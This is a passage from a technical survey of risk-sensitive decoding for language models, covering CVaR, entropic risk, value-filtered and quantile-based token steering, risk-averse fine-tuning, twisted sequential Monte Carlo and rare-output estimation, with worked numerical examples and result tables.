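A risk measure turns a distribution of scores into one number, which lets a program compare risky options with certain ones. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score within the lower α tail. When only a few scores are possible, the tail may have to include part of an outcome. For that case, Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give the formula

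CVaR = max over ν of [ν − (1/α) · average of max(ν − score, 0)].

The best ν is the α-quantile, which is 0 for the prompt in the worked example at α = 0.1. The average shortfall below 0 is 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the CVaR is −0.6/0.1 = −6. At α = 1, the CVaR is the ordinary mean, 3.8.

Unlike a quantile, CVaR depends on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. If the bad ending scored −1,000 instead of −10, the 0.25-quantile would still be 0, but the CVaR at that level would fall from −2.4 to −240. The weights in the quantile rule would also stay the same, because they depend only on which outcomes lie below the threshold.

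Entropic risk has no cutoff. It counts every score, but low scores count exponentially more:

V = −(1/β) · log(average of exp(−β · score)).

A larger β means more aversion to risk. The formula is the same as the one that gave B an equivalent score of 9.55 under exponential tilting, but with a negative multiplier. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain it as a worst case in which an imaginary opponent may change the probabilities to lower the average score, but incurs a penalty of 1/β for each nat of KL divergence.

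The table compares the three tokens, assuming that the base model writes the rest of the text.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 4 | −10 | 0 |
| Entropic value, β = 0.05 | 4 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Entropic value, β = 0.1 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Entropic value, β = 0.5 | 4 | −6.8 | 0 |

B has the highest mean, but A overtakes it once α falls below two thirds or β rises above about 0.05.

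### A plan abandoned halfway

Generating a text takes many steps, so risk-averse decoding also requires choosing when to measure the risk. Gagne and Dayan show why the timing matters with a two-stage problem. A decision-maker can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a gamble. The gamble yields 2 with probability 0.9. Otherwise it leads to a second choice, between a sure 0 and another gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

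Suppose the decision-maker maximises CVaR at α = 0.1. At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes are the cases that reach the second choice. Taking the second gamble in those cases averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, which beats the certain 0, so the decision-maker plans to gamble twice. But if the decision-maker applies α = 0.1 again at the second choice, the worst tenth of the second gamble is −2, so they abandon the plan and take the certain 0.

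This is fixed CVaR, which applies the same α to the remaining outcomes at every step. It is time-inconsistent, meaning that later choices can contradict the plan that justified earlier ones. Two other forms of CVaR avoid this inconsistency.

Precommitted CVaR measures risk only from the start and adjusts α along the way. The second choice arises with probability 0.1, and all of its outcomes belong to the original worst tenth, so α rises from 0.1 to 1.0 when the decision-maker reaches it. CVaR at α = 1.0 is the mean, so the second gamble is worth 0.7 and the decision-maker keeps to the plan.

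Nested CVaR applies the measure at each step to the CVaRs of the next step. The second gamble is then worth −2 from the beginning, so the plan is to take the certain 0, and that plan stays the same later. This method is consistent but can be extremely cautious. In a longer version of the problem, both options at the second choice also carry a 0.1% chance of ending at −5. From the start, that outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Reaching it requires a series of 10% chances, and nested CVaR at α = 0.1 treats each of them as certain, so the decision-maker accepts the certain loss of 4.

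The differences grow with the number of steps. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider a series of stages that each yield 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. With four stages and α = 0.1, nested CVaR is −4, as if every stage went wrong, while the worst tenth of the actual totals averages +0.88. Texts can have hundreds of steps, so the choice between the forms matters even more in text generation.

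### How the updated risk level becomes a token weight

The adjustment in precommitted CVaR follows a simple rule when the model writing the text is fixed. The score threshold t stays at the α-quantile of the starting distribution. After each step, the new risk level is the share of the remaining outcomes at or below t:

α(prefix + x) = F(t | prefix + x).

This equals the weight that the quantile rule gives to token x. In the two-stage problem, the threshold for the plan to gamble twice is 1. The level becomes 0 after the lucky first step, because the payoff of 2 is above the threshold, and 1 after the unlucky one.

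In the worked example with α = 0.26, the threshold is 0 and the level becomes 0 after A, 0.2 after B and 1 after C. The prompt's CVaR is then a weighted average of the tokens' CVaRs at their own levels:

CVaR at α = Σ p(x) · [α(x)/α] · (CVaR of x at level α(x)).

The factors multiplying the tokens' CVaRs are 0 for A, 0.231 for B and 0.769 for C, which are the quantile rule's next-token probabilities. The sum is 0.231 × (−10) + 0.769 × 0 = −2.31. CVaR is therefore the average score of the texts that the quantile rule produces. At α = 0.25, where the match with the threshold is not exact, C's level would be 0.95 instead of 1.

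The link also explains why the quantile rule has to keep its threshold fixed. Recalculating the threshold after every token repeats the mistake of fixed CVaR and, as shown earlier, can let the best possible texts into the lower tail.

### Writing the worst case or avoiding it

A risk-averse decision-maker uses the reweighted probabilities only to evaluate the options, then chooses the one with the highest CVaR. The quantile rule instead samples from the reweighted probabilities. At α = 0.26, the CVaRs of A, B and C are 4, −5.4 and 0, so a risk-averse decision-maker would always choose A, while the quantile rule never does.

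In their 2023 paper, Gagne and Dayan call their sampling a basic form of risk-"aware" control. They connect it with an earlier model of worry, in which a person first imagines bad outcomes as more likely than they are and then plans how to avoid them. The quantile rule covers only the first step.

To avoid the worst outcomes, they suggest weighting tokens by 1 − α instead of α, for example to reduce toxicity, but leave this for future work. The suggestion most naturally means weighting each token by one minus the share of its outcomes that lie in the tail. If the predictions are accurate, this weighting is exact conditioning on staying out of the tail. In the worked example, the worst 6% of outcomes are those that score −10, so this is the earlier case of conditioning on not scoring −10. It gives A a probability of 0.532, B 0.255 and C 0.213, and raises the mean from 3.8 to 4.7.

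This is also the same as sampling from the top 94% of outcomes, so the suggestion is a much milder setting of the upper-tail rule that Gagne and Dayan did test.

Avoiding a small tail changes the model's distribution far less than sampling from that tail. For the lowest 5%, the KL divergence over whole texts is log(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, when avoiding the tail and 3.00 nats when sampling from it. Errors in small probabilities also matter less. If the network estimates a 0.4% chance of ending in the tail as 4%, the weight changes from 0.996 to 0.96. The same error changes the weight tenfold when the rule targets the tail. The network must still recognise tokens that make a bad ending almost certain.

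The rule works by steering every later token. If a user's reply decides how B turns out, 5.1% of conversations still score −10, compared with 6% without steering. Choosing the token with the highest CVaR would prevent all the −10 scores, but the model would then write A every time.

### Removing tokens that are likely to end badly

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proposes a threshold in place of graded weights. The value here is the probability that the base model will finish the text safely. The program removes every candidate whose value is below a threshold c:

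p′(x) ∝ p(x) if V(prefix + x) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

The filter is meant to change safe answers as little as possible, because any change can make them less helpful or less fluent. It keeps the relative probabilities of all the tokens that pass, whereas exponential weighting by value changes the probabilities whenever the candidates' values differ.

If "safe" means not scoring −10, the values of A, B and C are 1, 0.8 and 1. The table compares two thresholds with the one-minus-tail weights. Its last column assumes that a user's reply decides B's outcome.

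| Rule | A | B | C | Share scoring −10 | Share scoring −10, user decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 6% | 6% |
| One minus the tail share | 0.532 | 0.255 | 0.213 | 0% | 5.1% |
| Filter, c = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0% | 6% |
| Filter, c = 0.9 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 | 0% | 0% |

With perfect values, any threshold above 0 removes unsafe texts, because a finished text has a value of either 0 or 1. A lower threshold acts later, and at c = 0.5 the filter does nothing until the bad ending itself comes up. A high threshold leaves a margin for wrong predictions and for events outside the program's control, but it also removes good texts. At c = 0.9, the mean score falls to 2.9 because the filter removes B's good endings.

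The paper proves a limit on such needless interventions. If the base model's chance of a safe text is p for a given prompt, then among the texts that would end safely,

share whose value ever falls below c ≤ [c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p)/p].

In the worked example p is 0.94, so the last factor is 0.064.

| Threshold | Upper bound | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 0% |
| 0.81 | 27.2% | 25.5% |
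| 0.9 | 57.4% | 25.5% |

The bound comes from the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V. Among texts that end safely, the average of these odds stays constant as the text grows. Here they start at 0.064. After the first token they are 0.25 for the 25.5% of safe texts that begin with B and 0 for the rest, which again averages 0.064. Because the odds are never negative and their average stays constant, Ville's inequality applies: among safe texts, the chance that the odds ever reach k times their starting value is at most 1/k.

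Across many prompts, the last factor becomes the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of requests for help, 84% of the unsteered answers in one test were harmless, so a threshold of 0.5 would disturb at most 16/84, or 19%, of the safe answers. The bound is useless for very risky prompts, because at the same threshold it reaches 100% when half of the base model's answers are unsafe.

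The proof assumes exact values. When the values are learned, the method sets c by measuring how often the filter would have changed safe answers in a held-out set. In the experiments, the rate of needless interventions closely followed the chosen target.

### Filtering compared with exponential weighting

The filter uses a prediction only to decide which side of the threshold c a token falls on, so prediction errors have no effect if every true value is further from c than the largest error. With exponential weighting at strength λ, errors of up to η can shift up to tanh(λη/2) of the probability from some tokens to others, which is 46% for λ = 10 and η = 0.1.

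The advantage reverses when a likely token lies close to the threshold. With c = 0.81, an error of 0.02 in B's value determines whether the filter keeps B, which shifts 30% of the probability. Under exponential weighting at λ = 10, the same error shifts at most 10%.

The experiments used three open models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the same value network for every method. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest to the base model's. They were about as helpful as the other methods' answers, and sometimes more helpful. The gains came mainly from answers that were already safe, since the filter did no better than the others on unsafe ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the value network's training data and judged the final answers, so the results may reflect its mistakes.

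Another test added random noise to the predicted values. The table shows the share of harmless answers with no added noise and at the highest noise level.

| Dataset | No steering | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Exponential, no noise | Exponential, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
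| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter was safer in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. But the exponential rule had a strength of only 0.2. Since the values lie between 0 and 1, the rule could change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so it had little effect for the noise to disrupt. The test shows that the filter remains useful with poor predictions, but not that noise damages exponential weighting more. On PKU-SafeRLHF, only the filter got worse as noise increased.

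The earlier *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-End Analysis* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) caps each token's probability according to its risk of a toxic ending, rather than removing risky tokens. Suppose the cap is one minus the risk. B's cap would be 0.8, so its base probability of 0.3 would stay the same, while the bad ending's cap would be 0. The cap matters most when a dangerous token has a high base probability. For example, a token with a base probability of 0.9 and a risk of 0.6 would fall to 0.4. Weighting by one minus the risk would lower it only to 0.78 if the only alternative were completely safe.

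### Choosing among finished answers

A program can also generate several complete answers and then choose the least risky one. Zou and colleagues do this with entropic risk. Each answer is already fixed, so the uncertainty is in its score, which varies because readers disagree about how good the answer is.

Suppose four people rate one answer 7 each, and rate another 10, 10, 10 and 2. The second has the higher mean, 8. Its entropic value is 7.3 at β = 0.1 but only 4.7 at β = 0.5, so a program that is cautious enough picks the first. The best-performing version of DARC keeps the answers whose entropic value is close to the highest and picks the one with the least disagreement.

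Zou and colleagues collected human ratings of answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. Compared with choosing the answer with the highest estimated mean, this version of DARC raised the average rating from 7.56 to 8.08. The average for the worst 10% of prompts, which is a CVaR across prompts, rose from 6.73 to 7.62. On the 20% of prompts where people disagreed most, DARC won 51 comparisons, tied 45 and lost 4. On the 20% where they disagreed least, it won 11, tied 80 and lost 9.

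A risk-averse rule does not guarantee a higher mean. If it does produce one, the reason may be that the answer with the highest estimated mean often ranks first because its mean was overestimated, and that such errors are more likely for answers whose scores vary widely.

Collecting several human ratings for every candidate answer is impractical in ordinary use. DARC can instead use a reward model to score several rewordings of each answer and treat the spread of those scores as a proxy for human disagreement. The rank correlation between the spread and human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for the answer's length and mean reward. The proxy can therefore identify many controversial answers, but it misses others.

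Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, set an explicit limit on CVaR. Their scores measure harm, so the upper tail is the one to avoid. For each prompt, the program generates several answers, keeps those that an automatic scorer rates below a cutoff, and declines to respond if none pass. To set the cutoff, people first rate the answers to a sample of prompts. The method then picks the highest cutoff at which an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of the worst human rating among the kept answers stays within the limit.

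The guarantee holds for large calibration samples even if the automatic scorer is poor, because the human ratings determine the cutoff. A poor scorer makes the program reject more good answers. The guarantee also applies to the population of prompts as a whole, so it can't be used to determine how large the tail is for any one prompt.

### Training a model to avoid its lower tail

Choosing between answers cannot help if all of them are bad. Fine-tuning can make good answers more common, but it changes the base model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) adapts RLHF, the standard method of training a model with rewards based on human preferences. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward, so excellent answers can offset terrible ones. The adapted version, RA-RLHF, updates the model using only the lowest-scoring texts in each batch.

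Training on failures from the beginning would leave the model with few good examples to learn from. RA-RLHF therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text and at first trains on the full batch. It then gradually discards the best texts until only the worst fraction α remains.

The main tests used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which was very old by then. The model had to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity.

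| Method | Film sentiment | Perplexity, film reviews | Non-toxicity, Jigsaw | Non-toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | −2.61 | 44.0 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| DExperts | −2.64 | not given | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| Quark | −2.01 | not given | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 44.3 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 | 47.4 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF did best on all three tasks, with a small loss of fluency. The toxicity results are more convincing than the sentiment result, which varied a lot between the three training runs (the standard deviation was 0.51 for RA-RLHF and 0.37 for ordinary RLHF). On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the sentiment score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

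Each batch in these experiments mixes texts from many prompts, and the lowest-scoring texts often come from prompts that were already hostile, so the tail mostly reflects differences between prompts. The results show that the model learned to handle difficult prompts better, but they do not measure how bad its rare failures are on an ordinary prompt.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define CVaR separately for each prompt and train one model for a range of risk levels. The user sets the risk level α when generating text. A small network turns α into a mixture of five learned adjustments to the model's attention parameters, which adds about 1% to the parameter count. A second network predicts the score threshold for each prompt and risk level, and training uses this threshold as ν in the CVaR formula given earlier.

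In both Gagne and Dayan's method and a risk-conditioned model, α sets the fraction of worst outcomes under consideration, but its effects are nearly opposite. Setting α to 0.05 makes Gagne and Dayan's method produce outcomes from the worst 5%, while the same setting would steer a risk-conditioned model toward improving those outcomes.

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the levels in between. The scores below are CVaRs of harmlessness for Safe-RLHF and of the probability of positive sentiment for the film task. Higher is better for both.

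| Model | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | Film reviews, α = 0.2 | Film reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

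The single model almost matched separate models trained for each risk level. Stating the level in the prompt of an untrained model worked poorly, especially for harmlessness. But the Safe-RLHF results give little reason for an adjustable level, because the most cautious fixed model came within 0.06 points of the adjustable one at both settings. The film results do suggest a trade-off between caution and average quality, although their standard deviations were around 0.2. Liu and colleagues report comparable performance for larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

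### Making an existing sampler risk-averse

CVaR can be reduced without retraining or a new sampling method, as *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, October 2026) showed for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Liang and Yu trade off CVaR, optionally mixed with the mean, against KL divergence from the original model.

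The difficulty is that the tail's threshold depends on the steered distribution, which in turn depends on the threshold. Liang and Yu separate the two problems. For any fixed threshold η, the CVaR formula turns each score into an adjusted score,

η − (1/α) · max(η − score, 0).

An existing sampler that aims for a high average can then use the adjusted scores without other changes. The method finds the best η, a single number, by comparing two points inside an interval, discarding the third of the interval next to the worse point, and repeating. The objective can have several local optima, so the method adds a quadratic penalty that leaves only one.

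In a test on Stable Diffusion, images of cats earned a higher reward if they compressed to smaller files. An existing sampler called SVDD raised the average reward from −96.0 to −73.0, and the risk-averse version raised it to −67.1. The average for the worst fifth of images rose from −123.4 to −89.7 with SVDD and to −78.4 with the risk-averse version. When the reward was a score of aesthetic quality, the risk-averse version barely improved on SVDD, raising the overall average from 5.92 to 5.93 and the average for the worst fifth from 5.52 to 5.53.

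The same calculation works for text when the finished text has a score. The program would weight each token by the exponential of the adjusted score, averaged over the token's predicted outcomes. A network like Gagne and Dayan's could estimate this average for any threshold. In the worked example, suppose α is 0.25 and the penalty is 10 points per nat of KL divergence. The best threshold is then 4, which gives A a probability of 0.64, B 0.31 and C 0.05, and 0.03% of texts score −10. The average of the worst quarter rises from −2.4 to 3.2, with a divergence of 0.16 nats.

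## Do token weights give the distribution they promise?

Most of the calculations so far assumed exact weights. A real program estimates the weights with a network and usually removes most of the vocabulary before applying them. FUDGE and the quantile rule aim for exact conditioning, so their practical value depends on how close the generated texts come to it.

### One wrong weight

Suppose we want the lowest 26% of outcomes in the worked example, and the network estimates B's chance of ending there as 0.4 instead of 0.2.

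| First token | Base probability | True weight | Estimated weight | Intended probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.231 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.769 | 0.625 |

Every text still falls in the lowest 26%, because the weights of B's two endings are correct. But the share of texts that score −10 is now 37.5% instead of 23.1%. Counting the texts that fall below the threshold, as Gagne and Dayan did to test their steering, would not reveal this error.

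A smaller error can do more harm when the tail is smaller. If the target is the lowest 6%, only B should have any weight. Suppose the network also gives A a 4% chance of ending in that tail. The products are then 0.06 for B and 0.02 for A, so a quarter of the texts are A, which scores 4.

### Text the network has rarely seen

A low average error on ordinary text doesn't rule out such mistakes, because errors on rare prefixes barely affect the average and steering can make those prefixes common. Sampling from the lowest 5% makes some texts 20 times as likely, so a kind of prefix that appears in 1% of the base model's texts can appear in up to 20% of the steered ones. Steering also favours tokens whose weights the network overestimates.

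One remedy, which Zhou and colleagues used for Q♯, is to train the network again on prefixes that steering has produced.

The network may have no examples of very rare outcomes to learn from. Gagne and Dayan used about 2 million sentences. An outcome with a probability of one in a million would appear about twice in a set of that size, with a 14% chance of not appearing at all.

### How errors grow with length

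*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which small errors add up. The base model writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at every step, and the target is texts without *c*. Exact conditioning gives *a* and *b* equal chances. Suppose the predictor overestimates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε and is otherwise correct. The probability of *a* at each step then becomes (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1.

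This bias is hard to notice at any one token, but it is always in the same direction. One way to measure its effect is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. At ε = 0.1, the distance from the intended distribution is about 0.12 for texts of 40 tokens, 0.37 for 400 and 0.87 for 4,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it approaches its maximum of 1.

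The error grows because the predictions are inconsistent with each other. An exact weight equals the average of the weights after each possible next token, so the intermediate terms cancel over a whole text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if a learned predictor also has this property, its error does not grow with length. Bootstrapping pushes a network towards this consistency, but training on final outcomes, as in FUDGE and in Gagne and Dayan's work, does not enforce it.

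In their second example, each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target favours texts with many 1s. If the predictor lags one token behind, its estimate does not reflect the candidate token, so both candidates get the same weight. Steering then has no effect, even though every estimate is within a factor of two of the correct value.

A late estimate can still show that the previous token was a mistake, so Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. At each step, it either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the predictor. In the long run, finished texts appear in the intended proportions even if the estimates for unfinished ones are wrong, as long as VGB can score finished texts correctly. On balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched the intended distribution better than simpler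 sampling methods on several measures. However, it uses computation to generate tokens that it later deletes.

### Cutting tokens and raising exponents

Truncation can make the token weights fail even when the predictor is perfect for the base model's outcomes. Suppose we again want the lowest 26% but first apply top-p at 0.75, which removes C and the bad ending. The predictor still gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 0.2, so the program always picks B. The only ending left is then the good one, which has a weight of 0, so the rule is undefined. If the program continues anyway, every text scores 10, the best possible score.

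A predictor trained on truncated output would avoid this contradiction, but the program would then sample from the tail of a different model. Top-p at 0.95 can remove up to 5% of the probability at each step. If it removes the full 5% every time, 54% of the base model's fifteen-token texts contain at least one token that truncation rules out. Truncation also differs from conditioning on texts without those tokens, because it ignores what is likely to follow each remaining token, as Alpay and Senturk showed for grammar masks.

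Exponents above 1 magnify errors as well as weights. If the network overestimates one token's weight by 10% relative to another's, GeDi's exponent of 30 turns that error into a factor of 17. A user who wants a stronger effect can apply the exponent to the finished text instead. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) does this in one example, multiplying each story's base probability by the tenth power of its probability of being toxic. The correct token weight is then the average of that tenth power over all completions, not the tenth power of the average.

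### Correcting the errors with many drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo methods carry many partial texts at once and correct their proportions along the way. Zhao and colleagues use a learned function called a twist, ψ, to estimate the average target weight of the finished texts that can follow a prefix. For a yes-or-no attribute, the ideal twist is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, which FUDGE also estimates.

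1. The program extends each of K drafts by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution q.
2. It gives each draft the weight [p(x)/q(x)] · [ψ(prefix + x)/ψ(prefix)]. At the last token, the finished text's true target weight replaces ψ(prefix + x).
3. It draws K drafts with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising drafts get copied and others disappear.
4. It repeats these steps until the texts end, then picks one in proportion to the final weights.

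The proposal can be the base model or the base model reweighted by the twist. With the reweighted proposal, a draft's correction weight is the average twist over its possible next tokens, divided by its current twist. This ratio is 1 when the predictions are consistent, so the method corrects the same inconsistencies that make errors grow with length.

In the earlier example, the network gave B a weight of 0.4, but the average weight of B's two endings is 0.2. Drafts that begin with B therefore get a correction of 0.5, while those that begin with C keep a correction of 1. This changes the ratio of B to C from 0.375 : 0.625 back to 0.231 : 0.769. With a limited number of drafts, the correction is partial. If we choose once, at the end, B's share is 37.5% with one draft, 29.7% with two and 24.2% with ten.

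The drafts can also be used to estimate the target's probability. In this example, the estimated products add up to 0.32 and the average correction is 0.8125. Multiplying the two gives 0.26, the true probability of the tail. The estimate is unbiased for any number of drafts and any twist that gives every target text a nonzero probability.

The amount of computation rises with K. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that sampling with twist-based weights takes two forward passes per token, one for the base model and one for the twist. Ten drafts would take 20 passes per token instead of one, though a program can run them in parallel. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues avoid training a twist. A bad twist also wastes drafts. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) notes that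 a bad twist can move the proposal further from the target than no twist at all, although a later accept-or-reject step still moves the samples back toward the target.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They wanted stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Drawing complete stories from the base model and reweighting them generally found none. Resampling partial stories with a learned twist worked but needed many drafts. Sampling directly from the twisted probabilities needed orders of magnitude fewer, and resampling then made little difference, so good token weights mattered more than resampling in this test.

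They also measured how far the distribution of single texts, drawn without resampling, was from the intended one. The table gives KL divergences in nats, which would all be 0 with perfect weights. The toxicity target here is smoother, proportional to the classifier's probability. PPO and DPG retrain the model instead of learning token weights.

| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in missing text |
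|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE's classifier loss | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.93 |
| Bootstrapping (soft Q-learning) | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.35 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.93 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.37 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.27 |

FUDGE's weights are exact in theory, but on toxic stories they missed the target by more than 3.00 nats, which is the whole divergence between a base model and the lowest 5% of its own outputs. Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive learning, which compares prefixes of texts that approximate the target with prefixes from the current twisted model. This concentrates training on the texts that matter, which may explain the improvement. The models were small even for 2024, so the ranking may not hold for current ones.

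### Measuring rare outputs

To check a predictor's estimate of a rare tail, we need to know the tail's true probability. Direct sampling takes about a million texts to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 reliably, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Such rare events still matter because ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million output would occur thousands of times daily.

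*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an unsafe model that produces harmful answers more often than the model of interest. It weights each harmful answer by its probability under the model of interest divided by its probability under the unsafe model. The unsafe model must fail in the same ways as the model of interest.

Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. At several checkpoints, they group partial drafts by the model's internal state, then copy or discard drafts until every group has about the same number. Each group's total weight stays the same. Suppose 98 of 100 drafts look harmless and 2 look risky. After resampling, 50 harmless drafts share a weight of 0.98, and 50 risky ones share 0.02. If five of the risky drafts and no others end in the rare event, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%, whereas 100 ordinary samples could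 only give multiples of 1%. A poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Liu and colleagues report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large models.

Exponential tilting can serve the same purpose. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues used it in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) to study unusually hard-to-read stories from an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model. Their program cuts a story, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that eventually produces the tilted distribution. They then combine samples from several tilting strengths to recover the original probabilities.

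*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) added a learned look-ahead function to this estimator. With a perfect function, the paper's basic method would give the exact answer. The learned functions were far from perfect but still useful. They reduced the variance by a median of 12%, equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations.

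Estimators can fail when events are rare enough. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They looked at rare inputs that make a small model choose a given token, not at rare sampled outputs. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method, which recombined parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their new method did better on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimated could score better.

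### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Published results for steering methods are hard to compare because each paper used its own prompts and classifiers. Lorandi and Belz ran twelve systems with their original settings on shared prompt sets, using up to 7,231 prompts and three random seeds. They found most of the systems by searching an archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2023 and keeping those with public code and models, and they added two prompted chat models. For sentiment and topic, they scored every text with three classifiers and used the average as the main score.

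The table covers eight of the systems. Prior CTG and DisCup learn prefixes that steer GPT-2, and BOLT optimises a set of logit biases for each text. The times are for sentiment control.

| System | Intended sentiment | Intended topic | Seconds per text | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.35 | 6.6 GB |
| DisCup | 91.5% | not tested | 0.50 | 5.0 GB |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.84 | 9.4 GB |
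| Llama 2 70B Chat, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.91 | 137.9 GB |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1.37 | 83.6 GB |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.42 | 1.5 GB |
| BOLT | 63.6% | not tested | 22.80 | 3.7 GB |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not tested | 0.19 | 9.2 GB |

GeDi nearly matched the best system on both tasks and was 13 times as fast as PPLM on sentiment. PPLM's topic score probably overstates how well it works, because it had word lists only for science and technology, the easiest topic for every system. Adding two examples to the chat models' prompts lowered their scores. Both chat models date from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions much better, so these results are weak evidence of how steering compares with prompting today.

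The new scores changed some rankings. On the PPLM paper's prompts, BOLT originally scored slightly higher than PPLM for sentiment (80.1% against 78.8%), but in the new test it scored 64.9% and PPLM scored 82.2%. On neutral prompts, DExperts fell from 95.4% to 50.5%, while DisCup fell only from 94.3% to 92.2%. Across the eight comparisons that Lorandi and Belz could make, the correlation between old and new scores was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

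The DExperts result seems more likely to come from a problem with the set-up than from a weak method. With two possible sentiments, uncontrolled text would also score about 50%, and Shi and colleagues had found strong control in their own tests of DExperts.

Every system did worse when it had to match both a sentiment and a topic. Prior CTG met both targets in 53.9% of texts, PPLM in 51.9%, and Llama 2 with an instruction in 48.4%.

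### Extra computation per token

The comparison did not include FUDGE, value steering or the quantile rule, so it gives no times for them on the same hardware. The work each method adds is still easy to count.

| Method | Extra work for each token |
|---|---|
| Logit bias | One addition per biased token |
| PPLM | Usually 3 to 10 gradient updates through the base model |
| GeDi | Two runs of a smaller guide |
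| DExperts | One run each of the expert and the anti-expert |
| FUDGE | One classifier run for each of 200 candidates |
| RAD | One run of a small forecaster for each candidate, often 20 |
| Quantile rule | One run of the base model for each of up to 50 candidates |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | One base run and one twist run for each of K drafts |

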